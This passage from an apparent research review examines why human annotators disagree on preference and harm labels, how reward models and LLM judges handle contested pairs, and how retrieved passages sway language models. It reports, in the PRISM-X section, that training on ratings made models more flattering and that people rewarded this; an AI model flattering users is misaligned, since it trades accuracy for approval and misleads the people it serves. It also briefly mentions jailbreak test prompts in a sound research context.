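The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list the causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
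| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other displays a command prompt |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? One answer has 356 words and the other 53 |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
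| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which mentions the Copenhagen interpretation |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | One answer lists ways to discipline a pet physically and the other rejects the idea |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | One answer attempts a garbled sum and the other calls it impossible |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
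| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Asked for an algorithm, each answer names one that solves a different problem |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75 per cent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or the meaning of an unclear prompt. They see these as individual preferences, a view that conflicts with the usual practice of treating dissent as noise.

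The frequencies depend on the prompts as well as the people. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, while nearly all of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. This probably explains why disagreements about safety are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

Assigning a cause to each disagreement is also a judgment. When the three researchers labelled the same pairs, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. The table also has no row for an annotator who stopped reading halfway, so if she picked the shorter answer, her vote could easily be recorded under "length".

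The last row covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts. Some annotators may have missed these mistakes, which would be an error on their part. Others may have noticed them and thought they mattered less than the rest of the answer. The 14 and 24 per cent are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on annotators' errors.

Reviewers in the TREC Legal Track had a lawyer's written account of what counted as relevant, and most of the overturned decisions were plain errors. HelpSteer2's guidelines give the top helpfulness score to an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", which leaves much more to the annotator's judgment. They are stricter in one example, which asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. A bare "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence gets 3. If the guidelines included enough such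 rulings, many disagreements about length would become errors, because the guidelines would settle how long an answer should be.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

There is stronger evidence that some ratings don't express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases, a person's scores for an identical exchange were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

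The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general. In PRISM, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges. Scoring a greeting out of 100 is also an odder task than choosing between two answers side by side, as MultiPref's annotators did. Even so, it would be hard to argue that every split vote in MultiPref reflects a stable difference in taste between annotators.

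Ghafouri and colleagues also point out a kind of disagreement that consistency checks miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could score a given response the same way every time and still disagree with the other two. The researchers would fix the instructions before trying to model this disagreement. That would make the votes easier to interpret, but whoever rewrote the instructions would have to choose among the three meanings.

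### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested what reward models learn from these votes. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, in two ways. One version learned from the majority's choice on each pair, and the other from every vote separately. On pairs that the models had not seen, the researchers recorded the predicted probability that a person would pick the answer with the higher score. These are the averages:

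| How people voted | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

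On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices favoured one answer as strongly when people split as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, a split weakened its preference only slightly. Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence on all pairs, but hardly improved their ability to distinguish contested pairs from settled ones. All the models had weaker preferences on ties, so they had learned to detect pairs where people see little difference.

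The formula doesn't require this, since a Bradley-Terry model can express an even split by giving both answers the same score. But to do that for a new pair, it has to predict from the text that people will disagree. It probably fails because contested pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as length. If most annotators prefer detailed answers on most prompts, the model learns to score detail highly, and it gives a 356-word answer a much higher score than a 53-word one. Some people dislike long answers, but their preferences affect the gap only by shifting the average.

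### Scores with a spread

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Zhang and colleagues' model gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, which describe a bell curve of the scores different people might give it. The difference between two answers' scores also has a bell curve. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted share of each verdict is close to its share of the actual votes.

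Suppose the mean difference between a plain and a technical answer is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68 per cent of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20 per cent will call a tie, while 23 per cent will significantly prefer the plain answer and another 23 per cent the technical one. Single scores would be equal for the two answers in both cases, so they would not distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

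The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model spots contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For single-score models, a smaller gap between the two answers' scores counted as a sign of disagreement. "Accuracy" below is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer that an annotator chose.

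| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-spread method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicting how many people give each grade from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

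The best distributional model gained about 0.16 in AUROC over the best Bradley-Terry model on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. Even so, a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still puts about a third of such comparisons in the wrong order. A larger single-score model doesn't solve the problem either. Nemotron, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so it tended to be more decisive about the contested pairs than about the others.

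A bell curve has one peak, so it describes two opposed groups poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible method, and its predicted scores had several peaks more often on HelpSteer2 examples with greater disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also keeps the split votes by training on the share of annotators who chose each answer.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is more selective. It filters out logically inconsistent labels and models the disagreement that remains. For example, one annotator might rate two answers good and normal while another rates them good and bad, but both prefer the first answer. The doctor and the daughter prefer opposite answers about warfarin, so they don't disagree in the paper's sense.

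### Contested prompts in benchmarks

Language models used to judge answers also often pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave one a standard prompt for comparing answers, which allowed ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 per cent of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6 and 57.3 per cent.

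The judge's choices also favoured particular policies. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. For unclear prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for asking what the user meant. Given "warfarin ibuprofen", an assistant that sought clarification would ask whether the user is a patient, a relative or a doctor. This takes an extra message, but may be the only way to find out whose need it is serving.

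The researchers used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge. In 21 of them, some systems had complied and others had refused, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. In six, a system had asked for clarification, and it lost five times. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks so that developers who choose a cautious policy don't lose marks. That would make the scores fairer, but the benchmark would no longer show how an assistant handles these prompts, which users would still send.

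### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how hidden context, such as the annotator's job, mood or instructions, affects a Bradley-Terry model. It proves that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

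By the end of training, the average win rate that the model's scores predict for each answer matches the one in the data. An answer with a higher average win rate must therefore get a higher score.

Suppose 55 per cent of the people who ask about warfarin and ibuprofen are relatives and 45 per cent are doctors. Answer A gives plain advice, B gives the same advice with figures on bleeding, and C gives only the figures. Relatives rank them A, B, C, and doctors rank them B, C, A.

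| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

The reward model ranks B first, although people prefer A to B by 55 to 45. If A's score is set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and -0.99 for C. The model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of people will choose B over A, when only 45 per cent do.

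Without C, A wins with an average of 0.55 to B's 0.45, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. So the choice between A and B depends on whether C, which nobody ranks first, is included. Adding copies of C would increase B's lead. With ten near-identical versions of C, B's average win rate would be (0.45 + 10)/11, or 0.95, while A's would still be 0.55.

Pooling also makes a TREC collection depend on which systems took part, but judging another document does not change the labels on those already judged. A reward model's score for an answer, however, can change with the other answers developers generate, even if every vote on the original answers stays the same.

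B is a decent compromise winner, since doctors rank A last and nobody ranks B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, but sometimes going against the majority. Developers could instead reweight the training formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that this can make the ranking respect pairwise majorities, which would put A first here. Choosing between a majority's favourite and a compromise is a value choice, which developers make, perhaps unknowingly, when they use the standard formula.

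Relatives who understood the rule could also exploit it. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win with 0.55. Hired annotators have little reason to do this, but people who care about how an assistant treats a political subject might.

The theory simplifies by assuming unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, so it could not include A, B and C for the same prompt. A real reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so the same effect would have to come from comparisons between similar kinds of answer on different prompts.

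### Strong preferences and mixed instructions

Votes also don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from richer families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students, but the students who need one may depend on the information. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of value from a paragraph about the grants and 20 per cent gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, yet the paragraph loses the vote by 80 to 20. The researchers proved that no method can always rank options by average value from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

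They also tested a simpler kind of hidden context in Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the combined file used to train the reward model doesn't record which criterion they were using. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

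Their distributional model detected the conflict. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1 per cent of predicted scores instead of the average, one version ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the standard model. Under this ranking, a very low score from one group, or under one instruction, comes close to vetoing an answer. That makes sense for instructions on cutting down a stop sign, one of their examples, but it might also penalise a technical answer that a doctor needs, because relatives would find it useless.

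### When averaging protects a reward model

The averaging argument from TREC also works for reward models, but only with certain kinds of noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by their true average value.

Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and annotators press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. The recorded share for the shorter answer is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1, or 54 per cent. With enough comparisons, the reward model will still learn that people slightly prefer the shorter answer. Now suppose nobody presses the wrong button, but a tenth of the annotators always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The shorter answer's share drops to 0.55 × 0.9, or 49.5 per cent, and more comparisons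 would make the model more likely to rank the longer answer first.

Less consistent annotators may also judge harm less strictly. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of the gap in ratings could come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent annotators also aren't necessarily right. A developer who filtered for consistency would end up with a stricter standard of harm, even without intending to.

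What developers do with the score matters as much as the noise in it. In a benchmark, B's lead of 0.53 over A puts one above the other, and the comparison ends there. An assistant in training is rewarded for every answer that scores higher, subject to the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, the best it can do is to make each answer more likely in proportion to

exp(score / strength of the penalty)

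If the original model was equally likely to give A and B, a penalty strength of 1 makes B 1.7 times as likely as A. At a strength of 0.1, B becomes about 200 times as likely. The assistant would then almost never give A, the plain answer, which 55 per cent of the people asking prefer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this kind of training as serving a "mythical" user whose preferences best fit everyone's votes. They calculated how badly it can serve real users on average. Suppose each person's value for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best possible assistant would deliver at least 2.5 times as much average value as the trained one. Standard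 training can do far worse, especially when the drift penalty matters and developers choose the compared pairs in certain ways. These are worst cases, and actual users may be much easier to satisfy.

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, and use it to rank assistants. A company that picks an assistant from such a leaderboard may get one that suits other people's work better than its own, but it can try another.

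The assistant could instead vary its answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always giving the answer with the highest Borda count hides the lack of consensus, and proposes a method that represents groups in proportion to their size. In the warfarin example, the assistant might then give A to 55 per cent of the people who ask and B to 45 per cent. Unless it knew who was asking, nearly half of the relatives would get the doctors' favourite, and more than half of the doctors would get the answer they ranked last.

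## PRISM and a Malaysian study: disagreement about values

To serve groups in proportion to their size, a developer has to know which groups exist and what each prefers. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 was about length and style. PRISM, a dataset led by researchers at Oxford, was built to find disagreement about values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. The workers included samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

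Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Each then had six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model continued the conversation. Nobody told participants what a good answer was, so unlike the reviewers in the Legal Track, they had no guidelines to misapply.

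### How the choice of participants changed the ranking

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for separate groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Performance also varied by subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

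Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Results varied so much across random samples of 100 participants that little separated the top ten models. Participants also wrote their own messages, so two regions could rank models differently because they asked about different things. A PRISM prompt normally has one rater, whereas three assessors judged the same documents in TREC-4. There is some evidence from near-identical prompts, such as the versions of "Does God exist?" asked by seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Preferences on such shared questions still differed from person to person.

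In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues let a sample of participants choose one model for everybody and measured how well it suited the rest. Samples of 10 or 20 people were more likely to pick a poor model than samples of 100. Samples of only American men tended to choose a worse model for the US population than representative samples did. But 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than 100 representative ones did, so an organisation that checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel, even though non-white participants were worse off.

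No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the most popular one in the US sample was a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

### What researchers have built on PRISM

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that participants wrote for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But some participants wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress. An answer about a disputed medical treatment could satisfy one of these groups and annoy another. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an assistant should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33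 per cent did not. These figures are approximate, since two people who coded the same answers reached a kappa of only 0.49.

PRISM may also miss conflicts because the models' answers were too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if all four answers are secular, nobody can record a preference for a religious one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that values varied widely within each country. When they sampled four ordinary answers from a model, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

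They then tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o chose the answers that a person with those values would prefer. Training barely worked with PRISM's original answers, but with deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat the original models in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A dataset can therefore include many religious annotators and still contain almost no information about what they want from a religious answer.

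In 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned to test models trained on their earlier ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared four versions of Llama without telling participants which was which. After one answer from each, participants chose as follows:

| Version of Llama | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for each person | 31.8% |
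| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| No extra training, but given a description of the person | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. This could mean that people want much the same thing in an ordinary conversation, or that the typical participant's 19 or so comparisons were too few to learn from. Part of the gain came from longer answers, and training made the models more flattering, which people rewarded.

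### Malaysia: acceptable answers and single winners

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry that training on a single winning answer discards others that are just as valid. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so someone from Sabah might reasonably answer 1963.

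Their study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts, based on local online discussions, about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants then judged each answer on its own as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A rule that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded other answers that most participants had accepted.

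The threshold is easy to reach, however. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the chance that an answer would get at least two votes out of three is

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 0.72

and the chance that at least two of the three answers would do so is

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ = 0.81

The 79 per cent is therefore about what chance would produce if each vote had a 65 per cent probability of being "acceptable". Under a stricter rule that required all three votes, 21 per cent of prompts had more than one winner, compared with 18 per cent expected by chance. The participants' written reasons suggest that they read the answers, but the 79 per cent figure alone is not evidence that different answers appealed to different cultures.

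In 70 per cent of cases, a single participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt, which isn't a disagreement either. In one example, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted the practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career. Keeping only the practical advice would still have given all three an acceptable answer. The 79 per cent figure does not separate out the worrying prompts, where some people accept only one answer and others accept only a different one.

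Chua and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Twenty people cannot represent Malaysia, and the researchers assigned prompts at random, so a question about Sabah may have had no judge from there. The models often gave cautious, similar answers when they were supposed to take different sides. The researchers also could not test what a reward model would learn, because they did not train one. A reward model scores the runner-up answer instead of deleting it, although strong training towards the highest score can have nearly the same effect as deletion.

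### Hateful or merely offensive

Annotators can disagree more sharply when they must choose one label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they were unanimous on only about half. Of the 950 contested posts in the test set, 43 per cent were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

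Muhumuza and colleagues think annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. HateXplain's annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which partly checks for careless reading. On posts where annotators were split between "hate" and "offensive", pairs who chose different labels highlighted the same words about as much as pairs who agreed. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed, so it is less likely that one of them missed a slur, but they could still have misapplied the definition of hate speech. The researchers warn that with three annotators and no record of their backgrounds, they cannot distinguish different values from noise.

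The researchers trained three classifiers, which matched the majority label on about 80 per cent of unanimous posts but only 55 to 58 per cent of contested ones. The classifier trained on majority labels was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 71 per cent when it was wrong about a hate/offensive split. A classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators was less confident, at 50 per cent, but did worst on contested posts. The researchers averaged its outputs and scored the result against the majority label, so its low score does not show that it failed to learn minority views.

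### Preferences formed by the question

All of this assumes that annotators have views to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on 60 years of survey research to argue that annotators often have none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 per cent death rate.

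The same thing happens with ratings of AI prompts. One annotator in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Nobody's values could plausibly explain the gap between the reactor ratings, but some of the smaller differences may reflect details that the researchers thought unimportant.

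The returning PRISM participants were steadier in their stated principles than in their judgments of particular conversations. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent said it still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, but 47 per cent edited theirs, mostly lightly, so many participants had evidently read them. Participants also rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 69 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably near-ties. People may hold lasting principles about AI and still have only a weak preference between two answers.

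### Telling value conflict, weak preference and error apart

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends treating disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when it comes from beliefs or experience. But a 2–1 vote looks the same in both cases. Suppose everyone thinks a post is offensive but not hateful, and each annotator mislabels it as hateful 20 per cent of the time. Exactly one of three annotators will call it hateful in 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or 38 per cent, of cases. The figure is also 38 per cent if nobody makes mistakes but 20 per cent of people sincerely consider the post hateful.

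Asking a hundred people once would not help, since about 20 would call the post hateful either way. Asking the same people again would. The person who pressed the wrong button has a 20 per cent chance of repeating the mistake, while the person with a sincere view should give the same answer nearly every time. A person who has misunderstood the instructions will also repeat herself, so a study needs her reasons as well:

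| Cause of the disagreement | If asked again later | After reading the other side's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of values | Same answer, and similar answers to related questions | Understands the reasons but keeps her answer |
| Weak preference | Answer varies with the day, wording or order | Could go either way |
| Error | Usually a different answer | Withdraws her answer when she sees what she missed |
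| Different reading of the instructions | Same answer | Changes her answer once somebody defines the term |

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried part of this on a language task. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of statements by whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so some disagreement remained after the errors were removed.

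The test can be too strict. One text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and annotators had to decide whether preprints could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered no because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". She later rejected this reason, although two colleagues accepted it. She was probably right to change her mind, because the text gives no maximum price, but in a dispute about values the same change could mean that she had given in to the group.

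Large disagreements between annotators don't necessarily reflect strong convictions. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. The further apart the original scores for a text were, the more the annotators changed them. Extreme scores tend to move towards the middle on a second try, but a developer who assumed that every wide gap came from strong convictions would still have been wrong about many of these texts.

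### Keeping labels, choosing juries and asking what is acceptable

The least committal remedy is to publish every label with an identifier for the person who gave it, as PRISM does. Zhang and colleagues went further with their dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts and annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices. Researchers can then look for people who dissent consistently and read the reasons they gave. But an assistant still has to give some answer, so whoever trains it must decide whose labels to use.

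Jury-style models make that decision explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men from four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit, predicts their votes and reports the typical result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge toxic comments, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many places as the dataset did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as many. Their juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

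The 14 per cent shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. A model predicts the jurors' judgments, so giving a few annotators much more weight magnifies both the annotators' own mistakes and the model's mistakes about them. The moderator who appoints the jury now has the power that the majority had. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests sortition, or selection by lot, using PRISM's records of who its raters were. A lottery stops the moderator from hand-picking jurors, but someone must still decide which population to draw from and which characteristics to balance.

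Another approach is to train a reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this by country with PRISM data, and checks whether each model ranks answers to opinion questions as people in that country do. Countries are convenient units, but grouping people by country can hide important disagreements within it. In a 2024 survey that Chua and colleagues cite, 49 per cent of young Malaysians supported keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment. A Malaysian reward model that scored either position higher would misrepresent nearly half of them. Separate models for Malays and East Malaysians would fit better, but 73 per cent of young Malays supported the privileges, so a Malay model would still misrepresent a sizeable minority.

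Asking people which answers are acceptable, instead of which is best, can reveal answers that suit several groups. In the warfarin example, relatives and doctors might both accept the plain advice with figures on bleeding. The developer must then decide what share of people has to accept an answer. If nearly everyone must, a few strict judges can block every answer to a divisive question. If half is enough, the assistant may give an answer that the other half finds unacceptable.

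## Which passages an assistant is given to read

Before a retrieval-augmented assistant answers a question, software chooses which passages it will read. Suppose somebody asks, "is aspartame linked to cancer". Aspartame is an artificial sweetener, and web pages give opposite answers to the question. A search engine may find thousands of these pages, but the assistant reads perhaps five passages from them.

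In a common design, a neural network called an encoder turns the query and each passage in the index into lists of numbers. The search engine scores a passage by multiplying its list by the query's, number by number, and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a query of (0.8, 0.6) and a passage of (0.9, 0.4) score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96, while a passage of (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.78. Training on relevance labels adjusts the encoder until passages that assessors accepted for a query score higher than other passages. A reranker, usually trained in a similar way, then processes the query together with each of the highest-scoring passages and scores them again.

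Both scores measure how well a passage matches the query, as the assessors understood a match. If the assessors didn't consider who ran a study or who paid for it, the scores will reflect these things only by accident. Many rankers also score each passage separately, so all five passages could describe the same study.

A person with a list of results can make up for some of this by looking at the site names, noticing that two headlines disagree, skipping a page that looks like an advertisement and scrolling down if she isn't satisfied. When the assistant shows an answer instead, she sees its wording and a few citations, but not the passages it read and didn't use or anything that ranked too low for it to read. Suppose 4 of the 20 best pages take a minority view, and the ranker picks among the 20 without regard to their views. A list of ten would omit the minority view 4 per cent of the time,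 and a set of five would omit it 28 per cent of the time.

### Which evidence models follow

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied which side a model takes when the passages it reads disagree. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, including the one about aspartame, and the researchers used Google to find pages on each side. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only these texts, and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate is how often the model agreed with it when it was paired with at least five opposing passages, with each pair shown in both orders. For LLaMA-2, one of the models they tested, the final data had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

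For every model except GPT-4, passages that matched the question closely had clearly higher win rates. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then had a Claude model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate, although people treat both as signs of credibility. Adding a first line that stated the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially.

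The last result is hard to defend, because the added line contains no evidence. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, since Claude had added them and they didn't make the claims more likely to be true. The models also weren't given web addresses or dates, so they couldn't use the publisher to assess a passage unless the text mentioned it. The models, which also included Claude v1 Instant, are now of historical interest.

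Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the publisher of information affects the answers of 13 open models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events that differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

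Repetition could reverse this order. When the researchers showed one social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When they showed the table once but named two users who supported it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind a claim. Further training reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79 per cent, while an instruction to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough.

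The two studies are compatible, since Wan and colleagues hid the publishers, while Schuster and colleagues used plain tables that matched the question equally well. Neither tested cases where a well-matched blog contradicts a poorly matched page from a regulator, which is likely in real searches. The leading models of late 2026 may also behave differently from those in either study. But if a ranker returns three near-copies of one article, a model swayed by repetition could treat them as strong support.

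### Relevance to a reader and usefulness to a model

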